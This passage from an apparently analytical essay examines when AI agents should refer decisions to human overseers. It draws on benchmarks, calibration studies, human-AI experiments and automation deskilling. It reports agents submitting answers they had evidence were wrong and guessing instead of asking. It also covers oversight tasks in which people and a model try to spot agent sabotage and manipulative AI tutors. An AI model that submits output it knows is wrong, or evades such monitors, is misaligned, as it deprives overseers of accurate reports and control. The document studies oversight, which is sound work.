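As a(x) rises while h(x) stays the same, the comparison rule refers fewer cases. If the agent improves from 70 to 86 percent on handwritten notes, the engineer's advantage shrinks to four points, less than the cost of asking, and the rule stops referring anything. The plant then makes 442 correct decisions, about as many as before once the cost of asking is subtracted. But this result depends on the agent's estimates being right. Suppose the agent believes it handles 95 percent of pressure readings correctly when the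 true figure is 40. The engineer, at 55 percent, would do better on these readings, but the rule never refers them to her. The agent's own calculation determines whether anyone consults her, even though a main reason for consulting her was that its calculations might be wrong.

Such estimates may be unreliable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence that agents based on four language models stated while working through tasks of up to 50 steps. This confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late. For example, an agent that always claims 80 percent confidence, but is right 90 percent of the time early on and 70 percent later, looks perfectly calibrated on average.

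Lin and colleagues also show that good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration over a whole task. With a 75 percent confidence threshold, an agent that is 99 percent sure of every step would never refer one to the human, but if its errors were independent, it would have about a 40 percent chance of making at least one in 50 steps. Errors in real runs are correlated, so the true chance could be higher or lower, and checking one step at a time would not reveal it.

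The designer therefore faces a dilemma. If the referral rule ignores the overseer's accuracy, the agent sends her strange and dangerous cases whether or not she can judge them. If the rule includes her accuracy, the agent has little evidence of how well she judges those cases, and it keeps more decisions for itself as it rates itself more highly. The plant's engineer then judges the cases she receives well but may never see the dangerous ones.

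### Whether mixed rules escape the dilemma

One compromise is to refer every high-stakes case and use the comparison rule for ordinary decisions. In the invented cases, the engineer would receive the notes, the leak alarms and the pressure readings, 300 decisions in all. After the deduction for asking, the plant would end up with 414 correct decisions, against 441 under the comparison rule alone. It would give up those 27 correct decisions to protect against the agent being less accurate than it believes. This improves the result only if the agent's true accuracy on pressure readings is below 43 percent. A developer who seriously suspects that the agent overestimates its accuracy by that much might reasonably accept the loss, particularly as errors do the most harm in these cases. The engineer would still be right on only 55 percent of the pressure readings.

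Referring only the cases that are both novel and uncertain cuts the number of questions to 100, but all of them are pressure readings, and the plant loses 15 correct decisions. The rule could also use a range for h(x) instead of a single number, to reflect how well its value is known. For a case with no record, the range runs from 0 to 1, so the designer still has to choose what to assume about the engineer. Assuming the best means referring every such case, as the novelty rule does, and assuming the worst means referring none.

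Random referral does better. Kiyani and colleagues note that an agent finds out whether support would have helped only when it asks for it, so an agent that asks only above the threshold never learns that the threshold is wrong. Under their algorithm, the agent also asks about cases below the threshold with a small fixed probability, and uses the results to correct both the threshold and the estimate behind it. At the plant, a probability of 5 percent would send the engineer an occasional cooling setting or leak alarm that the agent was sure about. This resolves the dilemma for decisions that recur every day, because the evidence on both accuracies no longer depends on which cases the agent chose to refer. But it is very slow for rare cases. If an anomaly occurs four times a year, the agent will refer it at random about once in five years.

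Which cases reach the engineer also depends on what the algorithm counts as help. Where an answer can be checked, Kiyani and colleagues count support as useful when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, but they treat turning a right answer into a wrong one as having no effect. If the engineer's answer is final and her errors are independent of the agent's, then on the 100 pressure readings she would correct about 16 of the agent's mistakes and change about 31 of its right answers to wrong ones. Over all 500 cases, she could correct about 54 mistakes. An agent that may miss no more than a fifth of these has to refer the notes and nearly all the pressure readings. It would meet its target, but the plant would make about 15 fewer correct decisions than if the agent referred only the notes.

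As a simpler measure, they suggest counting every changed answer as an improvement, but only where the support is reliable. About two in three of this engineer's changes to pressure readings would make the answer worse. They also allow for a measure of how much value support adds. If that measure subtracted the answers she spoils, it would amount to the comparison rule and need the same missing data.

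### What current agents refer

This all assumes that the agent follows its referral rule, but evidence from 2026 suggests that many agents would not have noticed that they should ask.

For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database-query tasks that leading models could mostly solve, and removed or muddled some of the information. Each task has three to five gaps, for a total of 1,131. A gap might be an undefined term, such as "quick" in a query for "quick pit stops" in motor racing, or a contradiction between two requirements. The design required that reference models solve no more than 5 percent of the tasks without asking, so guessing rarely works. The agent can question a simulated human, which is another language model with a list of stored answers. The simulated human gives the stored answer if a question targets a gap,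 and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

An agent finds most gaps only as it works, so one that questions its instructions only before starting would miss most of them. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of gaps when it had tools for inspecting the database, and 11 percent when those tools were removed.

The benchmark's measure, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that are relevant) with recall (the share of gaps it resolves by asking):

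Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The formula penalises asking too few questions as well as asking too many. An agent that finds four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80 percent recall but only 8 percent precision, so it scores 14.5 percent. In the results below, "solved" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
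|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
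| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

The low success rates partly reflect the requirement to resolve every gap. An agent that has a 61 percent chance of catching each of four gaps, independently, catches all four in only about 14 percent of attempts. Still, most of these models missed well over half the gaps. Trinh and colleagues found that the GPT models tended to proceed confidently from false assumptions, so they rarely considered asking. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a problem but carried on. In eight of the 20 database failures that the researchers classed as pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information, it had clear evidence that its output was wrong and submitted it anyway, although it could have asked. A confidence rule would not help with agents like the GPT models, because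 their confidence is high. An agent like Claude needs to be made to act on its doubts.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received 0.3 points for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received up to one more point at the end, depending on the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, asking about a new gap raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15 percent chance of being relevant. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved improved on tasks held back from training. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in programming tasks, and vice versa. The test sets had only 30 tasks each, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

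Instructions also affect the results, but a referral rule that works for one agent may do little for another. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests with commercial coding tools. Firm instructions to ask for missing information raised the share of tasks that OpenAI's Codex solved from 7 to 53 percent, but Claude Code's only from 3 to 15 percent. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring that information from existing code.

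Models showed the same reluctance to ask on other benchmarks. DiscoBench tests agents on web searches with ambiguous questions. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports that the best of eleven recent models got 43.1 percent right when nothing in the prompt hinted at the ambiguity. ProactiveBench hides objects in pictures behind blocks. According to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*, accuracy there fell from 98.3 to 8.2 percent because the models hardly ever asked for the blocks to be moved. Some models seemed more willing to ask, but they chose absurd requests just as readily, such as rewinding the video when the task was to interpret a sketch, so an apparent request for help can also be a guess.

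Agents have since improved quickly. The top score was 27.67 in an earlier ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, based on the share of tasks solved in three attempts. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. If the measure is unchanged, the best agents now find and resolve most of the gaps, and the failure to ask in early 2026 was probably temporary.

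Even a perfect score on HiL-Bench would provide little evidence about adverse selection. The simulated human always has the right answer to a relevant question, so the benchmark covers only cases where asking is worthwhile. The training rewards questions the human can answer and penalises the rest, and the agent gets no practice with a human who is confident but wrong.

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy in ordinary use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software vendor, puts the rate for the most complex goals at 16.4 percent of turns, but that figure does not appear in the text of Anthropic's article. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such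 as a planning mode may affect the result. Claude also made the study's classifications, including how complex each task was.

The increase gives the first premise some support, since harder tasks do produce more questions. The reasons for stopping suggest a milder kind of referral than the plant's. Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases and to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21 percent. Unclear requests accounted for 13 percent, missing passwords or access rights for 12 percent, and approval before an action for 11 percent. In many of these cases, Claude Code needed information the user was well placed to give, such as her own wishes or passwords. It referred a difficult decision to her in only some of them.

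Most of the agents' actions were low-stakes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of actions through its public API were irreversible. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That fits the prediction that people will have less work to do as agents improve, though the figures count interventions by people, not questions from the agent. Anthropic's study reports how often Claude Code asked questions and why, but not how often users answered correctly.

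## How well people judge the cases AI finds hard

How well an overseer answers depends on what the agent asks her. The agent may ask about a gap in the instructions, a hard question of fact, or what people value. Premise 2, that she is less accurate than usual on the referred cases and no more accurate than the agent, is plausible for only some of these questions.

### Three kinds of referred question

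Suppose the production manager tells the plant agent to "hold the Friday batch", and the agent can't tell whether to keep the batch in the reactor or move it to a storage tank. The manager knows what he meant better than the agent does, however much chemistry the agent knows. Premise 2 fails here because the human is the source of the right answer. HiL-Bench consists of gaps like this one, so its simulated human could always be right. A real overseer may be less dependable. The night engineer, for example, may also have to guess what the manager meant.

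The strange pressure reading raises the factual question of whether gas is building up in the reactor, and the answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Whether the engineer does better than the agent depends on her training, what she can see and hear, and how often they both err on the same cases. Experiments can test premise 2 for questions of this kind.

Now suppose the agent is certain that gas is building up. It can vent the gas, which will give several hundred people in the neighbouring town sore eyes for an afternoon, or it can keep the vessel closed and accept a small chance that it bursts and kills two workers. The decision belongs to the people who answer for the plant, and arguably to the town, because more chemistry won't settle it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* similarly argues that people are needed to judge whether AI behaviour matches human intentions,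 particularly in unfamiliar situations where an AI system can't reliably tell what people want.

But the engineer may never have thought about this trade-off, and her answer at three in the morning could differ from the one she would give after a week's thought. If her view isn't settled, it is unclear what "accuracy" means. One could compare her answer with her own considered view, but an agent that is good at predicting that view might then be more accurate than she is. Christiano's proposal to consult a human on one decision in 100,000 relies on a similar prediction. So premise 2 can hold even where she has the authority to decide, although predicting her view well doesn't give the agent that authority.

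One referral often mixes these questions. Let p be the probability that the vessel bursts, L the loss if it does, and B the value of the batch. Dumping the batch is better when

p · L > B, or equivalently p > B / L

If the batch is worth $250,000 and a burst would cause a loss of $500 million, the agent should dump the batch when the chance of a burst is above 0.05 percent. The agent may be better than the engineer at estimating that chance, but the loss includes injuries and deaths, and how heavily to count them is a question of value. If the engineer answers only "dump it", nobody can tell afterwards whether she differed from the agent on the chance of a burst or on how heavily to count the harm.

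### Lay participants and GPT-5-mini

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tests premise 2 on questions with known answers. The researchers gave 1,886 questions from nine sources to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and to 420 paid online participants, who were laypeople with experience checking AI output. Participants could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely entirely on AI. Three to five people answered each question and stated their confidence. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer and its average stated confidence in that answer.

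The comparison leaves out one set of simple factual questions because the model got 98.3 percent of them right. Of the remaining 1,586 questions, 40 percent were used to calibrate the confidence scores and set thresholds, and the other 952 were used for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on those 952 questions.

| Source | Task | One participant | Majority of participants | GPT-5-mini |
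|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FACTS Search | Finding facts online | 58.5 | 69.4 | 86.7 |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 51.5 | 61.1 | 80.6 |
| BIG-Bench | Mostly reasoning puzzles | 24.0 | 29.7 | 61.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 38.3 | 44.3 | 68.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 9.5 | 12.5 | 19.3 |
| Hidden Agenda | Spotting a manipulative AI tutor | 77.8 | 83.3 | 81.7 |
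| SHADE-Arena | Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 43.8 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Web of Lies | Spotting an AI assistant that defends falsehoods | 73.3 | 73.3 | 81.7 |
| All | | 43.5 | 49.9 | 68.9 |

The overall gap exists partly because the researchers looked for tasks on which AI substantially outperforms laypeople. It is therefore weak evidence of how people and AI compare in general. But such tasks suit a test of this argument, which concerns an agent more capable than its overseer.

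To find the questions a confidence rule would refer, the researchers picked those on which GPT-5-mini was least sure: the bottom tenth from each source, and the bottom fifth from BIG-Bench. On the 122 of these in the test set, the model scored 37.7 percent, individual participants 28.4 percent, and the majority vote of three participants 35.2 percent. People did much worse than usual and no better than the AI, as premise 2 predicts. They may not have done worse than the AI either, because the difference between them was not significant in a statistical model that allowed for variation between questions and between participants.

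People's accuracy also fell less than the AI's. Single participants trailed the model by 25.4 points over all questions, but by only 9.3 on the low-confidence ones. Referring 100 low-confidence questions would therefore have lost about nine correct answers, compared with about 25 for 100 questions chosen at random. Selection was favourable in relative terms, though referral still reduced accuracy. Some narrowing of the gap is unavoidable, because any informative confidence score picks out questions the model tends to get wrong. A little under a third of the fall in people's accuracy comes from the larger share of BIG-Bench questions in this group, and the rest from harder questions within each source.

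One can also write the gain from referral as the mistakes the overseer corrects minus the right answers she spoils. Let a be the agent's accuracy on the referred cases, h₁ the overseer's accuracy on those the agent would get right, and h₀ her accuracy on those it would get wrong. Before any cost of asking,

gain per referral = (1 − a) · h₀ − a · (1 − h₁)

Individual participants correctly answered 43.5 percent of the low-confidence questions that the model got right and 19.3 percent of those it got wrong. If they had answered 100 such questions in the model's place, they would have corrected about 12 mistakes and replaced about 21 right answers with wrong ones. To match the model's accuracy, they would have had to correct about 34 percent of its mistakes.

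### Combining people and AI by confidence

The researchers also tried combining the human and AI answers on all 952 questions. One rule used the human answer only when the people were confident and the AI was not. The best rules reached 69.3 percent, 0.4 points more than the AI alone, and the combined systems used the AI's answer on roughly 93 to 99 percent of questions. The study was too small to confirm a gain of that size, and the researchers estimated that they had about a 5 percent chance of detecting it.

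The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of questions. A rule that chose the right answer whenever either the AI or people had it would have scored about 78 percent, so the actual rules captured less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

Results on the 122 low-confidence questions were more encouraging. When the researchers analysed participants' answers individually, the combinations did significantly better than either people or the AI alone, but with majority votes, none of the differences was significant. The combinations reported for individual answers scored 38.0 to 39.7 percent, at most two points above the AI. Choosing perfectly between each participant's answer and the AI's would have scored 49.7 percent.

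The three deception tasks most resemble what a safety team might ask an overseer to judge. In SHADE-Arena, participants read a record of an AI agent at work and decided whether its behaviour was suspicious. They disagreed with GPT-5-mini on about 60 percent of the records. People tended to recognise frauds familiar from everyday life, while the model noticed sabotage hidden in routine operations, such as a wrong amount in an allocation. In Hidden Agenda, people caught attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, and the model caught suspicious links. A referral rule needs differences like these to identify which cases to send to people.

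However, the model's confidence was no use for choosing which deception cases to refer. A common measure of confidence scores, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The best version of GPT-5-mini's confidence score reached 0.81 on 191 questions drawn from all eight sources, but all 39 versions the researchers tried got about 0.5 on the deception tasks. Recalibrating such a score can't help, because the score contains no information about which answers are wrong.

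The SHADE-Arena results include a small example of adverse selection. The model was right on 58 percent of all test records and on five of the six where it was least confident. Individual participants were right 44 percent of the time overall but 22 percent of the time on those six. A rule that referred the model's least confident cases to people would have sent them these six, though six records are too few to support a conclusion.

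### Help from the model

The researchers then gave participants two kinds of help with the low-confidence questions. One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They answered 38.3 percent correctly, compared with 28.4 percent without help and slightly more than the model did alone. For every 100 questions, they replaced about 15 of the model's right answers with wrong ones instead of 21, and corrected about 15 of its mistakes instead of 12. Two-thirds of the improvement came from agreeing with the model when it was right, and the increase in corrections was not statistically significant. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong.

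An overseer who always copies the agent doesn't overturn its right answers or correct its mistakes, so her accuracy can rise even as her review becomes less useful.

Participants followed the model's wrong suggestions on some questions that were partly matters of taste, such as interpreting the humour of a cartoon caption. These were the closest the experiment came to questions of value. The researchers thought people might have an inherent advantage on such questions, but participants seemed to trust the model too much to use that advantage.

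For the other group, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones. It answered those it was confident about, passed the remaining fifth to a participant, and combined the results into a final answer. This worked well when a question could be split into separate searches. On FACTS Search, the majority of participants scored 55 percent, compared with 45 percent without help and 30 percent for the AI alone. On graduate-level science, the score fell from 50 to 8 percent.

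On the 17 deception cases, splitting the question reduced the score to zero. In one conversation, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten questions about subjects such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. An overseer who receives only the parts of a case that the agent finds difficult may never see the most important part.

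These results come from laypeople and a single model, and experts might do much better, especially on the science questions. Some of the questions may have been in GPT-5-mini's training data, since many came from public benchmarks. The low-confidence test group has only 4 to 46 questions from each source, so the results for individual sources are very uncertain.

### Fact-checkers who beat the AI where it was unsure

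In a much larger experiment, people did better than the AI on the cases it found hard. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and saw GPT-4o's estimate, x, of the probability that each was true. The researchers had calibrated the estimates so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements given a 70 percent probability were true.

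Let V(x) be the probability that people judge a statement correctly when they see the estimate x. An AI system deciding alone would call a statement true if x is above one half, and would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). In this experiment, the policy that gets the most statements right is to refer a statement to people when

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

This is the comparison rule, except that the researchers measured the human's accuracy instead of having the AI estimate it. When x was 0.5, the AI could do no better than chance, but people were right 62 percent of the time. They were more accurate than the AI when x was between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, they would have been right more often if they had copied the AI's verdict.

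The researchers tested this policy on 2,000 new participants. People without the estimates got 68.9 percent right, the AI alone got 73.3 percent, and the policy got 74.9 percent. Hiding the estimates on referred statements made almost no difference. That version got 74.7 percent, though with slightly different limits on what to refer. People who were less accurate than the AI overall improved the result because they were better where the AI was unsure. Without the estimates, they judged about 64 percent of the middling statements correctly, only five points below their average.

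The table compares the percentages of correct answers in the two experiments. For fact-checking, the uncertain cases are statements the AI rated at exactly 50 percent, and people saw that rating.

| | People, all cases | AI, all cases | People, uncertain cases | AI, uncertain cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mixed questions, one participant | 43.5 | 68.9 | 28.4 | 37.7 |
| Mixed questions, majority of three | 49.9 | 68.9 | 35.2 | 37.7 |
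| Fact-checking | 68.9 | 73.3 | 62 | 50 |

In all three rows, people do better relative to the AI on the cases it is uncertain about than on cases in general. The first experiment's results are consistent with premise 2 and the second's contradict it, but neither shows adverse selection overall. But both experiments used the AI's confidence to select cases, which tends to pick out its weaknesses. A rule based on novelty or stakes would not necessarily do that. Neither experiment deliberately tested situations that were new to both the people and the AI, and mistakes did no harm in either.

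The human contribution may also shrink as AI improves. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues combined the human results from 2024 with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. The share of statements worth referring to humans fell from 45.5 to 13.9 percent, and the gain from referring them, rather than letting the AI decide everything, fell from 2.3 to 0.4 points.

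Nobody tested people on the statements that Sol finds hard. The calculation assumes people would judge these as well as the statements that GPT-4o was equally unsure about, which may be too optimistic. Sol can consult the same web pages as the participants, so searching may do little to settle the statements it is still unsure about. Some of them may have no clear answer. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol's verdict differed from the official one, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

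### Expert readers in medicine

Both experiments tested laypeople, whereas medical researchers have studied referral to experts. CoDoC, a 2023 system, uses a diagnostic model's confidence score to decide whether to rely on the model or leave the case to a clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system that grades liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. By dividing the work between them, the system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74 to 92 percent and performed about as well as an established test of liver stiffness.

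The scans that were hard for the model were not especially hard for the experts, so premise 2 looks weak here. But these figures describe the whole system. They do not include the radiologists' accuracy on the scans the system referred to them, which the argument depends on.

Some apparent evidence that experts do well on the cases AI finds hard is circular. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* cites a comparison of GPT-4o with a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together. The model agreed fully with the board in 56.1 percent of cases. It did acceptably on standard cases and worse on complex ones, such as prostate cancer that had spread. But the comparison treated the board's decisions as correct, so it could not have revealed any mistakes the board made.

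Experts can also use an AI's advice badly. The Wharton AI and Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* summarises a discussion in which Moehring described a study of hundreds of radiologists. The AI tool outperformed about three-quarters of them, but those who saw its predictions did no better on average than those who did not. They gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as separate evidence, even though it was often based on the same information as their own. This double-counting made their performance worse when the AI was uncertain, which is when a confidence rule refers cases to humans.

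Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists with their own lay participants, using a simple model of how people combine evidence. Let s be the probability a person would assign on their own evidence, x the AI's estimate, and p the person's final judgment. The model is

logit p = b · logit x + c · logit s

where logit p is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Someone who combined independent evidence correctly, starting from even odds, would have b = c = 1. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and c = 0.87, so they weighed their own evidence about right but made little use of the AI's. The fact-checkers had b = 0.8 and c = 1.6, which means they took the AI's estimate almost at face value but greatly overrated their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. If so, a plant that replaces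 a lay overseer with an expert gets better-judged confidence, but may have more trouble getting her to use what the agent knows.

### Private information and shared mistakes

Besides expertise, people can have an advantage because they have information the AI lacks. In the fact-checking experiment, participants reported using outside sources for 64 percent of statements, while GPT-4o had no internet access. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of interviews and similar studies, found that clinicians often complained that AI tools lacked information the clinicians had, such as what they observed at the bedside. This was the clinicians' opinion, and the review notes that AI can still predict accurately without the full context. If the plant's developer installs a microphone and trains the agent to recognise the sound of escaping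 gas, the engineer loses one such advantage, and the agent has less reason to ask her.

It also matters whether people and the AI make the same mistakes. In the fact-checking experiment, their assessments were only weakly correlated, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. In the GPT-5-mini experiment, the majority of participants was right on about half of all questions but on fewer than a third of those the AI got wrong. The majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of questions, compared with about 15.5 percent if their mistakes had been unrelated. Some of the overlap is because questions from certain sources, such as Humanity's Last Exam, are hard for everyone.

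Good confidence scores can't make up for not knowing how judges' mistakes overlap. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider two or more judges who each give a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no question, and a fixed rule that turns those probabilities into a single answer. The theorem states that if the rule is never less accurate than the worst judge in any situation, it must essentially always follow the same judge, except when another judge is completely certain.

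An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 90 alarms at the plant turn out as follows.

| Engineer's view | Agent's view | Alarms | Gas | Sensor fault |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gas, 80% sure | Gas, 80% sure | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Fault, 75% sure | Fault, 75% sure | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Gas, 80% sure | Fault, 75% sure | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fault, 75% sure | Gas, 80% sure | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent and the engineer are both perfectly calibrated. When the engineer says "gas", for instance, she is right on 40 of 50 alarms. Working alone, each would get 70 of the 90 alarms right. If the agent refers every alarm on which it is less than 78 percent sure, it keeps the 50 it attributes to gas and gets 40 right. The engineer gets only 20 of the other 40 right, though the agent would have got 30. Together they make 60 correct decisions, fewer than either would make alone.

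The engineer and the agent are each right on 78 percent of cases overall, but the engineer is right on only half of the cases the agent refers to her. Adverse selection can therefore occur even when the overseer is no less capable than the agent.

Anyone at the plant who compiled this table would notice that every disagreement was a sensor fault. Answering "fault" whenever the two disagreed would give 80 correct decisions. Peng and colleagues note that successful methods for combining judgments generally rely on either independent predictions or learned knowledge of how the predictions and outcomes are related. Nobody can guarantee that humans and AI make independent predictions. Learning how their mistakes overlap requires records of both judgments and the outcomes, so novel cases remain a problem.

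A developer can still look for an overseer whose evidence differs from the agent's. A second AI system may be a poor choice because it may miss the same things the agent does. Moehring suggests that a slightly less accurate AI, trained on information people don't already have, may help them more than the most accurate one. At the plant, an engineer who can inspect the vessel may likewise be more useful than a better engineer who sees only the readings the agent has analysed.

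The participants in these two experiments judged many cases in a row in a single session, but an overseer at a plant may go months without a difficult referral and lose some of her skill.

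## How rare and late referrals weaken human judgment

Before the plant had its agent, the engineer set the valves herself, so when a strange reading came up, she had already been working on them all evening. Now she gets a phone call about one after the agent has handled everything for months. The reading is the same, but she has less recent practice, has less time, knows less about what led up to it, and relies on the agent's summary. This arrangement therefore makes her less accurate on the cases referred to her.

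Let h* be the accuracy she would have on those cases if she were in practice, unhurried and fully informed, and let d be the accuracy that the arrangement costs her. With a_ref for the agent's accuracy on the same cases and c for the cost of asking,

gain from referral = (h* − d) − a_ref − c

Selection affects h* and a_ref, which depend on the cases the agent refers, but the loss d would remain even if the agent chose cases at random. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the engineer was right on 91 percent of decisions overall and 55 percent of the novel ones. If d is ten points, those figures fall to 81 and 45 percent. The agent is still right on 70 percent of the novel cases, so referring them results in 25 fewer correct decisions per hundred, instead of 15 fewer. The heatwave made both the engineer and the agent less accurate, but d widens the gap between them because it lowers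 only the engineer's accuracy while the agent stays in practice.

To measure d, the plant could give an engineer who still runs a similar reactor by hand the same cases, the night's full record, and plenty of time.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants, with further examples from aircraft cockpits. In her account, a designer who considers human operators unreliable automates as much as he can and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. Typically, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

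Taking over a process requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings the process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. If the process then behaves oddly, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his last action. Finding the fault also requires knowledge, which people acquire only by acting and seeing the results, and which they recall less easily the less they use it. A takeover usually means that something is wrong, so it requires more skill than usual from an operator whose skill has faded.

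Watching closely won't keep the operator ready either. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She also considers the monitor's task impossible when the designer installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator then has little basis for judging whose decision to accept.

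If an agent notices when to ask for help, the engineer no longer has to watch the display, but she still loses practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Bainbridge saw this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since an operator who keeps it knows he can take over if he has to.

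### Lost practice

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a fall of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

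The AI did not choose which patients the doctors examined unaided, so the fall cannot have come from the AI keeping the easy cases. Other changes might explain it. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been busier, or the patients different. Something else about the later months may also have lowered detection, since even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations. That was a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the AI was introduced, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Centres with high initial rates also showed the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after a good period. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026),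 a critical review, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Its search found no other direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI.

A prospective trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a different AI system. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

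| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after using the AI. The inexperienced doctors found more with the AI but did not clearly keep the improvement, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial weakens the case for a loss of skill but doesn't rule out such a loss.

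Doctors in both studies kept performing colonoscopies, and in Poland nearly half of the examinations after AI was introduced still took place without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less focused and feel less responsible when working without it. According to *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), it is uncertain whether focus or gaze changed at all. An engineer whose agent makes every routine decision gets hardly any practice, so Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly to her than to these doctors. However, the two studies do not measure how much skill she would lose.

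### Little time to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, of how quickly people respond when a partly automated car hands them control. Take-over time runs from the alert, or from the event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, and averages under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. In a few studies, drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do.

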